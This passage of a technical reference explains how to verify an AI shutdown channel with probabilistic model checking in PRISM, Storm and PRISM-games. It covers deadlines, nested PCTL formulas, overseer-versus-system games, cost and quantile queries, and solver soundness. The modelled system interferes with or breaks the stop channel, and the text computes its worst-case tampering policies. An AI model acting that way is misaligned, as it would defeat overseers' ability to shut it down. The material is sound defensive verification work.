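At twelve steps, Pmin is lower than the probability under either fixed policy. The worst policy tampers twice, while there is still time for a broken channel to matter, and does not tamper again before the deadline. An engineer who tested only a system that always carries on and one that always interferes would wrongly conclude that a threshold of 0.895 was safe. The policy must track how many steps are left, because it acts differently in the same state depending on that number. Forejt and colleagues construct such policies by recording the best action for each state and number of remaining steps.

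The definition of P also lets a modeller restrict the requirement to a class of policies, although in practice the class usually contains all of them. Excluding policies that use a clock would remove the worst case at twelve steps, but almost any computer has a clock.

The deadline affects both the probability and the policy that produces it, so it helps to compute the probability for a range of deadlines before choosing one. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) do this for a children's board game in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, plotting the highest probability of winning within each limit from 0 to 40 rounds. For a shutdown channel, the plot should show the minimum probability, Pmin, instead.

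### Starting the clock at the alarm

The figure of 0.574 is a poor measure of how well stop orders work. Under "always carry on", the probability that the system is not yet off after five steps is 0.426. Most of that (0.328) comes from cases where the overseer still hasn't noticed the misbehaviour. Cases where the overseer has noticed but no order has worked yet add 0.092, and cases where the channel is lost add only 0.006. If every stop order worked the first time, the 0.574 would rise only to 0.590.

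Someone who wants to know whether the system stops when told to should therefore state the requirement from `alarm`. It is tempting to write this as

```
"alarm" => P>=0.98 [ F<=5 "off" ]
```

which means "if the state is `alarm`, then the system is off within five steps with probability at least 0.98". PRISM returns true for this formula, and would do so even if stop orders never worked. As PRISM's *Property Specification* explains, the tool by default reports the value in the initial state. Here that state is `fault`, where `"alarm"` is false, and an implication with a false condition is true. The modeller has to ask for all states explicitly:

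```
filter(forall, "alarm" => P>=0.98 [ F<=5 "off" ])
```

Older versions of PRISM checked every state by default, so a properties file written for one of them can return a meaningless "true" in a current version.

The corrected formula is true for the running example because the probability of reaching `off` within five steps of an alarm is 0.989. With a threshold of 0.99 it is false, and extending the deadline would not make it true, because the probability never rises above 0.9/0.91.

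On its own, a requirement that starts at the alarm rewards a channel whose alarm never goes off. If no reachable state carries the label `alarm`, the formula is true of all of them. It therefore needs companions that cover detection:

```
P>=0.65 [ F<=5 "alarm" ]
P<=0.1 [ !"alarm" U "lost" ]
```

The first requirement is that the overseer notices the misbehaviour within five steps with probability at least 0.65. It holds, because the lowest probability is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.672, for a system that always carries on. The second limits the probability that the system breaks the channel before anyone notices. It also holds, because the highest probability is 0.091, for a system that always interferes. If one of the three requirements fails, the engineer knows whether to check the monitors or the stop order.

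The filter checks every state labelled `alarm`, which can be stricter than intended. Suppose the overseer can send only three orders and the model counts them. The probability of success is 0.988 before the first order but 0.9 when only one order remains, so the formula fails with a threshold of 0.98. If the deadline should run from the moment of detection, the modeller needs a separate label for the state just after detection.

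An alternative is to put the condition inside the path formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows several temporal operators to describe a single path, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues list G (a → F b), "whenever a happens, b happens later", among its common patterns. For shutdown this gives

```
P>=0.98 [ G ("alarm" => F "off") ]
```

Starting from `fault`, this path formula holds with probability 0.989 if the system always carries on and 0.990 if it always interferes. Interfering raises the probability because a run in which the system breaks the channel unnoticed contains no alarm and so satisfies the formula. This version needs the companion requirement on `lost` even more than the filter does.

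Storm can also compute a true conditional probability. In the board game Volk and colleagues use as an example, players try to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their highest probability of winning is about 0.63, but it drops to 0.32 given that the raven at some point gets within one step of the orchard. For the shutdown channel, the corresponding query `Pmax=? [ F "off" || F "alarm" ]` returns 0.989.

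A conditional probability averages over all the ways an alarm can arise. Suppose one alarm in a hundred comes after tampering that has left only a 0.5 chance of shutdown. The conditional probability is then 0.99 × 0.989 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.984, which passes a threshold of 0.98. The filter would report a failure, because the probability of shutdown is only 0.5 from one of the states labelled `alarm`. If the system can influence which kind of alarm occurs, the filter is the safer choice.

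### Keeping shutdown available throughout a run

The requirements so far concern the chance of shutdown from one kind of state. An overseer may also want shutdown to remain likely at every moment. In PCTL, this takes one P operator inside another:

```
P>=1 [ G P>=0.98 [ F "off" ] ]
```

The requirement is that, with probability 1, the run never enters a state from which the chance of eventual shutdown is below 0.98. This is the natural numerical counterpart of `AG EF off`, with a minimum probability in place of "some path".

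A model checker evaluates such a formula from the inside out. It finds the states that satisfy the inner requirement, labels them, and then computes the probability that a run stays among them. In `lost`, the probability of reaching `off` is zero, so the inner requirement fails there for every threshold q above zero. A bad stop order can lead even a system that never interferes into `lost`, so the outer probability is below 1 and the whole formula is false.

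Better equipment changes this verdict only if it makes `lost` unreachable. P≥1 [G φ] requires φ to hold in every state the model can reach, because for each of those states, some policy reaches it with positive probability. A route to `lost` with a probability of one in a billion violates the requirement, just as it violated `AG EF off`.

Lowering the outer threshold helps, but a small change in the inner threshold q can still change the result sharply. In the Markov chain where the system always carries on, the probability of eventual shutdown is 0.989 in `fault` and `alarm`, 1 in `off` and 0 in `lost`. With q = 0.98, only `lost` fails the inner requirement, and a run avoids `lost` with probability 0.989. With q = 0.99, `fault` and `alarm` fail too. Every run starts in `fault`, so the outer probability drops to 0.

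A small change in the model can cause the same drop. If stop orders led to `lost` with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, and failed harmlessly with probability 0.08, the chance of eventual shutdown would be 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978. With q = 0.98, the outer probability would again fall from 0.989 to 0. The modeller should check the inner probabilities with PRISM's `filter(print, Pmin=? [ F "off" ])` before choosing q, and keep q well away from them.

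In the MDP, where the system can interfere, q = 0.98 already gives an outer probability of 0 under every policy, including "always carry on". Forejt and colleagues warn that nested formulas can have subtle meanings because each P is evaluated over all policies afresh. The inner P covers everything the system could do from `fault` onwards, so its value is 0.899 regardless of what the system does under the policy used for the outer P.

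Three weaker forms are usable, and all of them hold in the MDP:

```
P>=0.89 [ G P>=0.89 [ F "off" ] ]
P>=0.9 [ G<=5 P>=0.89 [ F "off" ] ]
P>=1 [ P>=0.89 [ F "off" ] W "lost" ]
```

The first lowers the outer threshold, and its outer probability is at least 0.899. In this model it adds nothing to a plain `P>=0.89 [ F "off" ]`, because a run avoids `lost` exactly when it ends in `off`. It is useful when the model has a state of weakened control, such as one where the system has disabled half the monitors and the chance of shutdown is 0.6. A run that passes through this state and ends in `off` counts toward the plain requirement but not the nested one.

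The second form applies only to the first five steps. The probability of staying out of `lost` for that long is at least 0.901, so the formula passes with an outer threshold of 0.9, although it would fail without the time limit. With an outer threshold of 1, it would fail even if the limit were a single step, because one attempt at interference can break the channel.

The third form uses "weak until", which means that the first condition must hold until the second becomes true, or forever if it never does. This form requires shutdown to stay likely while the channel works. A separate requirement, such as `P<=0.11 [ F "lost" ]`, limits the risk of losing the channel. The highest probability of ending in `lost` is 0.101, so this requirement also passes. Splitting the requirement in two makes it easier to read and keeps a rare loss of the channel from deciding the whole verdict.

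Nested upper bounds can fail in the dangerous direction. Suppose that someone wants to say that the system rarely gets into a state from which shutdown is unlikely, and writes

```
P<=0.05 [ F P<0.5 [ F "off" ] ]
```

In the two-state model, the system in `alarm` can comply or refuse forever. The inner formula is true only if the probability of shutdown is below 0.5 under every policy. Under "always comply" the probability is 1, so the formula is false in `alarm`. It is also false in the other state, so the requirement passes even though the system can refuse every order. Writing `!P>=0.5` instead of `P<0.5` fixes this, because it is true if at least one policy brings the probability below 0.5.

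A nested formula can also require the system to stay off. The server that restarts stopped processes with probability 0.001 per step satisfies "eventually off" at the first stop. Replacing `"off"` in the target with `P>=0.99 [ G<=10 "off" ]` requires at least a 0.99 chance of staying off for the next ten steps. The server just meets this requirement, since 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.9900, but fails if the period is eleven steps.

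### When the overseer chooses too

So far the overseer has had only one thing to do in `alarm`. Suppose that there is now a second option, which is to cut the power. This turns the system off with probability 0.97, but with probability 0.03 it destroys the remote connection while a backup supply keeps the system running. In PRISM's language the new option is one more command:

```
[cut] s=1 -> 0.97:(s'=2) + 0.03:(s'=3);
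```

If the model is still an MDP, Pmin from `fault` falls from 0.899 to 0.882, because the worst policy also makes the overseer's choices and cuts the power every time. Pmax stays at 0.989, but under a policy in which the system cooperates. Neither value applies to a competent overseer facing an uncooperative system.

A turn-based stochastic game does. It is an MDP in which each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. In this case `fault` belongs to the system and `alarm` to the overseer. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, introduced a logic for such games called rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards). It puts the names of one or more players in front of the P operator:

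```
<<overseer>> P>=0.89 [ F "off" ]
```

The formula is true if the overseer has a policy that achieves a probability of at least 0.89 against every policy of the system. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, checks such formulas. With `Pmax=?` in place of the threshold, it returns the highest probability that the overseer can guarantee. From `fault` with no deadline, this probability is 0.899, the same as when the overseer could not cut the power.

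The overseer's best choice in `alarm` depends on how much time is left:

- With one step left, cutting the power is best, because it works with probability 0.97 and a stop order with probability 0.9.
- With two steps left, the overseer should send an order first and cut the power if the order fails harmlessly. This gives 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.97 = 0.9873, compared with 0.97 for cutting at once and 0.981 for two orders.
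- With no deadline, the overseer should keep sending orders, which gives 0.989. Cutting the power at any point would exchange a small chance of permanent failure for a larger one.

For any finite deadline, the best policy is to send orders until one step remains and then cut the power. The benefit is small if the clock starts in `fault`, because a power cut does not speed up detection. With five steps, the overseer can guarantee a probability of 0.582 instead of 0.574.

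Chen and colleagues point out that these games are determined, meaning that one side can always enforce its goal. If the overseer can't guarantee a probability of at least 0.9, then the system has a policy that keeps the probability below 0.9 whatever the overseer does. When a check fails, an engineer can therefore study the specific policy the system could use to resist.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a similar game in which a human operator gives a robot directions and the robot decides how fast to follow them. One example query is whether the human can ensure, with probability at least 0.6, that the robot reaches its target without crashing, no matter what the robot does.

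A turn-based game fixes who moves first, and this can decide the result. Suppose the overseer has two stop channels and can use one, while the system can jam one. If the overseer moves first, the system jams the chosen channel and the guaranteed probability of shutdown is 0. If the system moves first, the probability is 1. If both choose simultaneously, the overseer can guarantee 0.5 by picking a channel at random. This last case requires a concurrent game, which PRISM-games also handles. Parker notes in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* that the best policies in concurrent games are random, whereas in a turn-based game without a deadline each player needs only one fixed action per state.

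These games also assume that both players see the exact state, which is cautious about the system but optimistic about the overseer. If the modeller gave the overseer a turn in `fault` and allowed a stop order there, the overseer would follow the computed policy and send one as soon as the misbehaviour began, before noticing anything. The overseer's choices should therefore depend only on what a real overseer would know, which in this example means restricting them to `alarm`. Parker observes that when information is hidden, researchers have studied games much less than MDPs, so tools offer little help with more complicated cases.

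The formula `<<overseer>> P>=0.89 [ F "off" ]` treats the system as a pure opponent, but a real system might only aim to finish its task and resist shutdown when the two conflict. PRISM-games can give the players separate goals and compute an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. The probability of shutdown at equilibrium would often be higher than the guaranteed value, because the system would resist only when doing so serves its task. But this result depends on the modeller specifying the system's real goal. The guaranteed value holds whatever the system's goal is, so it is the better basis for a safety requirement.

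## Writing the cost requirement

A system that is off after five steps may have deleted a thousand files in that time or none, and a deadline counts both runs as successes. To tell them apart, the modeller attaches numbers to what happens before the stop. In the running example, every step in `fault` costs 10 and every step in `alarm` costs 3:

```
rewards "cost"
  [carry_on]  true : 10;
  [interfere] true : 10;
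  [stop]      true : 3;
endrewards
```

These figures are invented, like the probabilities. A step in `alarm` has a lower cost because we assume that an overseer who has noticed the misbehaviour can restrict what the system does while the stop orders go out. The states `off` and `lost` have zero cost for now, which is wrong for `lost` and causes a problem below.

### What the numbers can stand for

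The simplest cost is time, with a 1 on every step before the end. The 10 and the 3 make more sense as harm, such as the number of records the system corrupts per step. The cost could also be the overseer's effort, which is zero in `fault` and perhaps 1 for each stop order. Or it could be lost work, which is incurred at the stop itself, when killing a process destroys its unsaved results.

These quantities can conflict, since killing the process immediately keeps the harm low but loses the most work. Adding them together requires deciding how many lost hours equal one corrupted record, so it is usually better to give each its own cost structure and refer to it by name, as in `R{"harm"}` or `R{"effort"}`. If a property names no structure, PRISM uses the first one in the model file, so reordering the file can change the answer without warning. Forejt and colleagues define costs as non-negative,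 so a modeller also can't enter useful work as a credit against harm.

### Expected cost and the infinite answer

The obvious requirement limits the average cost until the system is off:

```
R{"cost"}<=60 [ F "off" ]
```

PRISM and Storm accept this formula. They compare 60 with the highest expected cost over all policies. That cost is infinite in the running example, so the formula is false for any finite limit.

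Forejt and colleagues define the cost of a run as the sum of its costs up to the first target state, or as infinity if the run never reaches one. Under this convention, every policy in the example has an infinite expected cost, because it has a probability of at least 0.011 of ending in `lost` and never reaching the target. In general, the highest expected cost is finite only if every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the lowest is finite only if at least one policy does. In the two-state model, where the system can `comply` or `refuse` and each step has a cost of 10, the lowest expected cost is 11.1, but the highest is infinite because the system can refuse forever.

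The convention is defensible, since a system that nobody can stop may go on doing harm indefinitely. But like `AG EF off`, it gives the same result whether the channel loses systems rarely or often. PRISM-games accepts two other versions of the operator, `Fc` and `F0`. `Fc` assigns a run that misses the target whatever cost it has accumulated. `F0` assigns such a run zero cost, so it would be a poor choice for shutdown, where missing the target means losing control.

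### Why losing control can look cheap

A common way to get a finite number is to widen the target:

```
R{"cost"}max=? [ F "off" | "lost" ]
```

Every run ends in one of the two states, so the average cost is finite under every policy. A system that always carries on spends an average of five steps in `fault`, at a cost of 50, and then incurs an average cost of 3/0.91 ≈ 3.3 in `alarm`, for a total of 53.3. A system that always interferes spends an average of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 steps in `fault`, at a cost of 18.2. It reaches `alarm` with probability 0.909, which adds 3.0, for a total of 21.2.

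The second system escapes the overseer's control in 10.1% of runs and the first in 1.1%, yet the second has less than half the expected cost. Most of the difference is real, because the overseer notices tampering sooner. The rest comes from the widened target, since cost stops accumulating when control is lost. If an engineer repaired the channel so that tampering never succeeded, and the system stayed in `fault` in the cases where it used to reach `lost`, the expected cost under "always interfere" would rise from 21.2 to 23.3, making the repaired system look worse by this measure.

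Averaging only over the runs that end in `off` doesn't help, because the averages are then 53.3 and 21.5, which are in the same order as before. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists such averages, called conditional costs, among the properties that Storm can compute.

Assigning a cost L to entering `lost` does help. The expected cost is then 53.3 + 0.011·L if the system always carries on and 21.2 + 0.101·L if it always interferes. The two are equal when L is about 357, and above that interfering has the higher expected cost. With L = 1,000, the totals are 64.3 for carrying on and 122.1 for interfering.

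PRISM leaves out the cost of the target state, so a charge for losing control has no effect if it is placed on `lost` and `lost` is part of the target. PRISM also applies an action's cost whatever the action leads to. One solution is to multiply the charge by each action's probability of leading to `lost` and add the result to that action's cost. With L = 1,000, `interfere` costs 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 and `stop` costs 3 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13. This gives the correct average cost but the wrong cost for any single run, because even runs that never lose control include part of the charge. A modeller who needs the cost of individual runs can add a state that the model passes through once on the way to `lost`, and put the whole charge there.

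Where should L come from? One answer is to let the harm continue. If each step in `lost` also costs 10, the total over an unlimited run is infinite again, but the total over a fixed period is not:

```
R{"cost"}max=? [ C<=100 ]
```

`C<=100` adds up the cost of the first 100 steps, whatever state the run has reached by then. The total is 63.6 if the system always carries on and 120.1 if it always interferes, but over periods of 37 steps or fewer, carrying on has the higher cost. Because the comparison depends on the number of steps, the modeller has replaced a guess about L with a guess about how long an uncontrolled system would go on doing harm, which is at least an empirical question.

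If losing control would be a catastrophe, neither version works well. With L at a million, the expected costs are about 11,000 and 101,000, and nearly all of each comes from L multiplied by the probability of loss. The 53.3 and the 21.2 are too small to affect the rounded totals. In that case it is clearer to limit the probability of `lost` in a separate requirement and use cost for the ordinary harm.

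### What an average guarantees

Even a finite average guarantees little about how long any particular shutdown takes. For example, one channel might always need five steps, while another needs one step in 99% of cases and 401 steps in the remaining 1%. Both take five steps on average, so both satisfy `R{"time"}<=5 [ F "off" ]`.

Markov's inequality gives the strongest bound that follows from an average alone. Let c be the expected number of steps until shutdown. Runs that take n steps or more contribute at least n times their probability to c, and the other runs contribute at least zero, so shutdown takes n steps or more with probability at most c/n. This bound is 0.01 when n is 100c, so an overseer who knows only that shutdown takes five steps on average can be 99% sure that it takes fewer than 500. The second channel nearly reaches the bound, since it takes 401 steps with probability 0.01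 and the bound for 401 steps is 5/401 ≈ 0.012.

In the running example, a run under the slowest policy, "always carry on", takes 6.1 steps on average to reach `off` or `lost`. From that average alone, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at least 99% of runs finish within 610 steps, whereas the model shows that at least 99% finish within 22. If someone uses the requirement as a specification, a supplier could meet it with a quite different channel that has the same average but a far longer tail.

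In *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) observe that engineers may accept a mean as a first indicator but ultimately care about the shape of the whole distribution.

### A budget and a probability

Cost-bounded reachability is the probability of reaching a target before the accumulated cost passes a given limit. Volk and colleagues show Storm's notation for it, which puts the name of the cost structure in braces after the `F`:

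```
Pmin=? [ F{"cost"}<=30 "off" ]
```

The result for the running example is 0.356. A budget of 30 covers two steps in `fault` and up to three stop orders, while a third step in `fault` would leave no budget for an order. If the system always carries on, which is the worst case here, the overseer notices within two steps with probability 0.36, and the orders then work with probability 0.989. If it always interferes, the probability of shutdown within the budget is 0.717.

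Runs that miss the target need no special convention. A run that ends in `lost` counts as a failure, just like a run that reaches `off` at a cost of 31, so a loss of control can never improve the result. If every step has a cost of 1, the formula becomes an ordinary deadline. Accidentally leaving out the braces also produces a deadline. `F<=30 "off"` allows 30 steps instead of a cost of 30, and returns 0.899.

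PRISM's property manual describes limits on time but no such limit on cost, so a PRISM user can build the budget into the model. The usual method, as Hahn and Hartmanns describe it, is to add a variable that keeps track of the cost so far. In the running example it can go in a second module, which PRISM synchronises with the first through the action names:

```
module meter
  c : [0..31] init 0;
  [carry_on]  true -> (c'=min(31,c+10));
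  [interfere] true -> (c'=min(31,c+10));
  [stop]      true -> (c'=min(31,c+3));
endmodule
```

The query is then `Pmin=? [ F ("off" & c<=30) ]`. The counter stops at 31 because the exact cost doesn't matter once it exceeds the budget of 30. With this counter, the number of states can grow in proportion to the budget. Storm avoids this growth by keeping the costs out of the state space and repeatedly solving the smaller model.

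An overseer may find it easier to name the required probability than the budget. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, define a quantile query as one that takes a probability p and returns the smallest budget within which the run reaches the target with probability at least p. These are the budgets for the running example:

| Required probability of `off` | Always carry on | Always interfere | Worst policy |
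|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | 23 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 83 | 33 | 83 |
| 0.89 | 113 | 63 | 116 |
| 0.9 | 113 | none | none |

A shutdown that costs 53.3 on average thus needs a budget of 83 for a probability of 0.8. No budget is enough for 0.9, because the probability never exceeds 0.899 for a system that always interferes. For a probability of 0.89, the worst policy needs a larger budget than either fixed policy. As with deadlines, it tampers early, in its first two steps, and then carries on. Hahn and Hartmanns note that the best or worst policy for a cost-bounded requirement may depend on the cost so far as well as on the current state.

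Storm can also compute quantiles directly, from a formula whose budget is a variable. According to a comment in Storm's source code, the search may not end unless the probability bound uses `>` or `<=`. In the running example, the minimum probability approaches 0.8991 as the budget grows but never reaches it. A requirement of "at least" that limit holds with an unlimited budget but fails for every finite one, so a search for the smallest sufficient budget would never end. If a "more than" requirement holds with an unlimited budget, it also holds for some finite budget.

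The target of a quantile query can include a second quantity. *Energy-Utility Quantiles* studies the smallest energy budget within which a system achieves more than a given utility with a required probability. In a shutdown model, the same kind of query could return the least harm an overseer must accept to let the system save a given amount of work before it stops.

A quantile doesn't measure how far runs exceed the budget. If 1% of shutdowns exceed a budget of 213, they might cost 220 or 200,000. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over a fixed worst share of runs, such as the costliest 1%, and *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) treats it for MDPs. In the running example, suppose that the system always carries on and that entering `lost` costs nothing extra. The average cost until `off` or `lost` is 53.3, 99% of runs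 cost at most 213, and the costliest 1% cost 259 on average. If entering `lost` adds a cost of 1,000, the overall average rises only to 64.3, but the average over the costliest 1% rises above 1,000, because 1.1% of runs enter `lost`.

PRISM's manual does not include conditional value at risk among its cost properties. For a fixed policy, it can be calculated from the probabilities for a series of budgets, which together give the whole cost distribution. Hahn and Hartmanns obtain all the probabilities up to a given budget in a single computation. Finding the policy with the worst conditional value at risk is harder, because the policy that maximises the mean cost may not maximise the average cost in the tail.

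### Limiting probability and cost together

If a requirement has to hold under every policy, combining a probability limit with a cost limit is easy:

```
P>=0.89 [ F "off" ] & R{"cost"}<=60 [ F "off" | "lost" ]
```

The tool can check the two limits separately, because every policy meets both exactly when every policy meets the first and every policy meets the second. Both limits hold here, with values of 0.899 and 53.3.

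Separate checks are not enough when someone is looking for one policy that meets both limits. Hensel and colleagues give the example of limits on time and energy: the policy that saves the most time may waste energy, and the policy that saves the most energy may waste time. The overseer's choice between sending a stop order and cutting the power has the same structure. Suppose that the run starts in `alarm` and that a power cut also costs 3. Sending orders until one works gives a 0.989 probability of shutdown at an expected cost of 3.30. Cutting the power at once gives 0.97 at a cost of 3. If the overseer wants a probability of at least 0.98 at an expected cost of at most 3.1, each limit is attainable by itself. The combined query is

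```
multi(P>=0.98 [ F "off" ], R{"cost"}<=3.1 [ C ])
```

and its answer is false. Even a policy that mixes the two options at random reaches only 0.976 at a cost of 3.1. `C` stands for the total cost of the whole run, which here equals the cost until `off` or `lost`.

By default, a threshold inside `multi` holds if at least one policy meets it, even if others don't. A result of "true" for a safety requirement therefore shows only that the system could behave safely. According to PRISM's manual, these queries accept only costs attached to actions, which is why the cost structure at the start of this section uses action names.

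When the system makes the choices, `multi` is useful for finding attacks. An overseer might tolerate a policy that is expensive and a policy that sometimes breaks the channel, but not one that does both. Returning to the original example, which starts in `fault` and has no power cut, the query is

```
multi(P>=0.05 [ F "lost" ], R{"cost"}>=40 [ C ])
```

The query is false because no policy meets both of its thresholds. A policy that breaks the channel with probability at least 0.05 has an expected cost of at most 39.4. Each threshold can be met separately, since the maximum probability of `lost` is 0.101 and the maximum expected cost is 53.3.

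Replacing both thresholds with `max=?` gives a Pareto curve, the set of value pairs in which the system can't increase one value without reducing the other. Storm's *Properties* page describes the same type of query. Alternatively, the modeller can fix one threshold, maximise the other value and repeat this for a series of thresholds, as one of PRISM's example files does.

For the running example, the curve is a straight line. "Always carry on" is at one end, with a loss probability of 0.011 and an expected cost of 53.3, and "always interfere" is at the other, with 0.101 and 21.2. A system that interferes once and then carries on is in between, at 0.060 and 35.6. Along the line, each extra percentage point of loss probability reduces the expected cost by about 3.57, which is the break-even charge of 357 divided by 100. An overseer who considers a loss of control worse than 357 units of ordinary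 harm should worry most about the "always interfere" end.

The curve also prevents double counting. With a charge of 1,000 for a loss of control, adding the two separate worst cases gives 0.101 × 1,000 + 53.3, or about 154. The true maximum is 122.1, because no single policy produces both worst cases.

The cost limits in these `multi` queries apply to averages and share their weaknesses. Percentile queries replace them with budgets. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) shows how to compute one policy that keeps several quantities within their limits, each with its own required probability. For an overseer who can either kill the process or let it save its work first, such a query could require harm of at most 30 with probability 0.95 and at most an hour of lost work with probability 0.8. The harm limit has the higher probability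 because exceeding it is worse than losing more than an hour of work.

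## Computing the answer and checking the computation

The four-state channel can be solved with a pocket calculator, but a model of a real channel may have millions of states. PRISM and Storm need methods that can handle models this large, and some of these methods can return a wrong number without warning. To answer a query such as `Pmin=? [ F "off" ]`, the tools build the state space, find the states where the answer is exactly 0 or 1, and solve equations for the rest.

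### From the model file to equations

The tool starts in the initial state, applies every command whose condition holds there, and records the states it reaches. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no new ones. The running example produces four states, five choices and ten transitions. If a variable such as a counter of stop orders has no upper limit, the process may never end.

The tool next runs a graph search, which uses only the existence of transitions and ignores their probabilities. For Pmin, it starts with the set containing only `off` and keeps adding any state in which every action has at least one transition into the set. It adds `alarm` first and then `fault`. It never adds `lost`, so the probability of shutdown from `lost` is exactly 0. If the system could also `refuse` in `alarm`, the tool would add neither `alarm` nor `fault` and would return 0 without any arithmetic.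 A similar search finds the states with probability exactly 1, here only `off`. Exact results matter for a threshold such as `P>=1`, because 0.999999 does not meet it.

Two unknowns remain: the lowest probability of shutdown from `alarm` (a) and from `fault` (f). They satisfy

a = 0.9 + 0.09a

f = min{ 0.2a + 0.8f, 0.5a + 0.45f }

Linear programming replaces the minimum with two inequalities, which prevent f from exceeding either expression in the braces. The solver then finds the largest a and f that satisfy all the constraints. The inequality for `carry_on` reduces to f ≤ a and the one for `interfere` to f ≤ (10/11)a, so a = 90/91 and f = 900/1001, or about 0.899. For Pmax, the inequalities are reversed and the solver minimises. Volk and colleagues note that this method is popular because users can easily add their own constraints.

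Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its exact values, and looks for a state where another action would do better. Under "always carry on", both values are 0.989. Interfering once from `fault` would lower f to 0.95 × 0.989 ≈ 0.940, so the policy switches to `interfere` there. This lowers f to 0.899. Going back to `carry_on` for one step would raise f to 0.917, so the method stops.

Value iteration starts with 1 for `off` and 0 for everything else, and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations. This is the same as the deadline calculation, so after k rounds f is the lowest probability of shutdown within k steps. The first three rounds give 0.9, 0.981 and 0.988 for a, and 0, 0.18 and 0.340 for f. With a deadline of k steps, the tool stops after k rounds. Without a deadline, f approaches 0.899 but never reaches it, so the tool needs a rule for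 when to stop.

Value iteration is popular because each round takes little computation. Volk and colleagues compared it with policy iteration on their board-game model with 22,469 states. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds, and the two answers differed by less than a millionth.

### When to stop iterating

Value iteration usually stops once no value changes by more than a chosen precision from one round to the next. But values can change slowly while they are still far from the answer. With a precision of 0.1, value iteration on the running example stops after six rounds, when f rises from 0.574 to 0.657. The true value is 0.899, so the error is more than twice the precision.

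When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision from its default of one millionth to 0.1, the computed highest probability of winning their board game fell from 0.631 to 0.582. That error is smaller than 0.1, but it would still change the verdict on a requirement of "at least 0.6".

Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so it can underestimate a probability when it stops. Underestimating the probability of shutdown is a safe error, but underestimating the probability of a loss of control is not. Suppose that a step in the model stands for a millisecond. In each step, the system breaks the channel with probability 0.0000009, and the overseer notices the misbehaviour with probability 0.0000001. The probability that the system breaks the channel first is therefore 0.9. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate of this risk from 0 to 0.0000009. If the method is set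 to stop when the estimate changes by less than a millionth, it stops there, and a requirement that the risk be at most 0.1 wrongly passes.

Measuring the change relative to the current value helps, but the method still stops near 0.45, half the true risk, after about 700,000 rounds. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that with either stopping rule the result can be arbitrarily far off, however small the threshold.

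Interval iteration solves this by running value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The upper run starts with 1 for every state except those where the graph search found 0. The true value always lies between the results of the two runs, and the tool stops when the gap is small enough.

| Round | `alarm`, lower | `alarm`, upper | `fault`, lower | `fault`, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
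| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.18 | 0.923 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.340 | 0.910 |

Interval iteration can sometimes decide a requirement with a threshold before the gap closes. After two rounds, the upper bound for `fault` shows that `P>=0.95 [ F "off" ]` is false. Showing that `P>=0.89 [ F "off" ]` is true takes thirteen rounds, because the lower run is slower. In the millisecond model, interval iteration takes about 13.8 million rounds to narrow the gap to one millionth, but the result is correct.

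The upper run can get stuck. If the overseer may also `wait` in `alarm`, which leaves the state unchanged, and the query asks for Pmax, the equation becomes a = max{ a, 0.9 + 0.09a }. This holds for a = 1 as well as for the correct 0.989, so an upper run that starts at 1 stays there. The cause is an end component, a set of states that the system can stay in forever under some policy, with every state still reachable from every other. Merging each end component into one state before iterating, and dropping the actions that only circulate inside it, fixes the problem.

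Optimistic value iteration avoids a full second run. It runs ordinary value iteration, raises the results slightly to guess an upper bound, and tests the guess with one more round. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. For example, a guess of a = 0.99 and f = 0.9 gives 0.9891 and 0.9 in the next round. Neither value has risen, so the lowest probability of shutdown from `fault` is at most 0.9. If a value does rise, the method iterates further and guesses again. In the board game, the method took 0.018 seconds, only slightly longer than ordinary value iteration.

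Storm offers both methods, and Hensel and colleagues found that they take little extra time, so there is little reason to accept the ordinary stopping rule for a safety requirement.

### Rounding errors and certificates

Even a sound method can give a wrong answer because of rounding errors. Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Hensel and colleagues give the example of 1/10, which double precision can store only with an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Such errors accumulate, though they normally matter only when the result is very close to the threshold. The two-state chain at the start of this reference shuts down within two steps with probability exactly 0.99, so an error in the last digit could change "at least 0.99" from true to false.

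Storm can avoid rounding by calculating with fractions, which gives 900/1001 for the running example. In large models the fractions can become very long, which makes value iteration slow. A faster alternative is to always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value stays between them.

The program itself may also contain mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for one sound method has an omission that causes trouble on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also found that the interval iteration for expected costs in mcsta, another model checker, never finishes on some inputs. In response, they wrote a new implementation of interval iteration for probabilities and used a proof assistant to prove it correct, from the mathematics down to the floating-point operations. They report that it is competitive in speed with existing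 tools.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, leave the solver unverified and check each of its results instead. Their version of Storm outputs a certificate, a short list of numbers that a much simpler program can check. A certificate for the running example could look like this:

| State | Lower bound | Rank | Upper bound |
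|---|---|---|---|
| `off` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `alarm` | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |
| `fault` | 0.89 | 2 | 0.9 |
| `lost` | 0 | ∞ | 0 |

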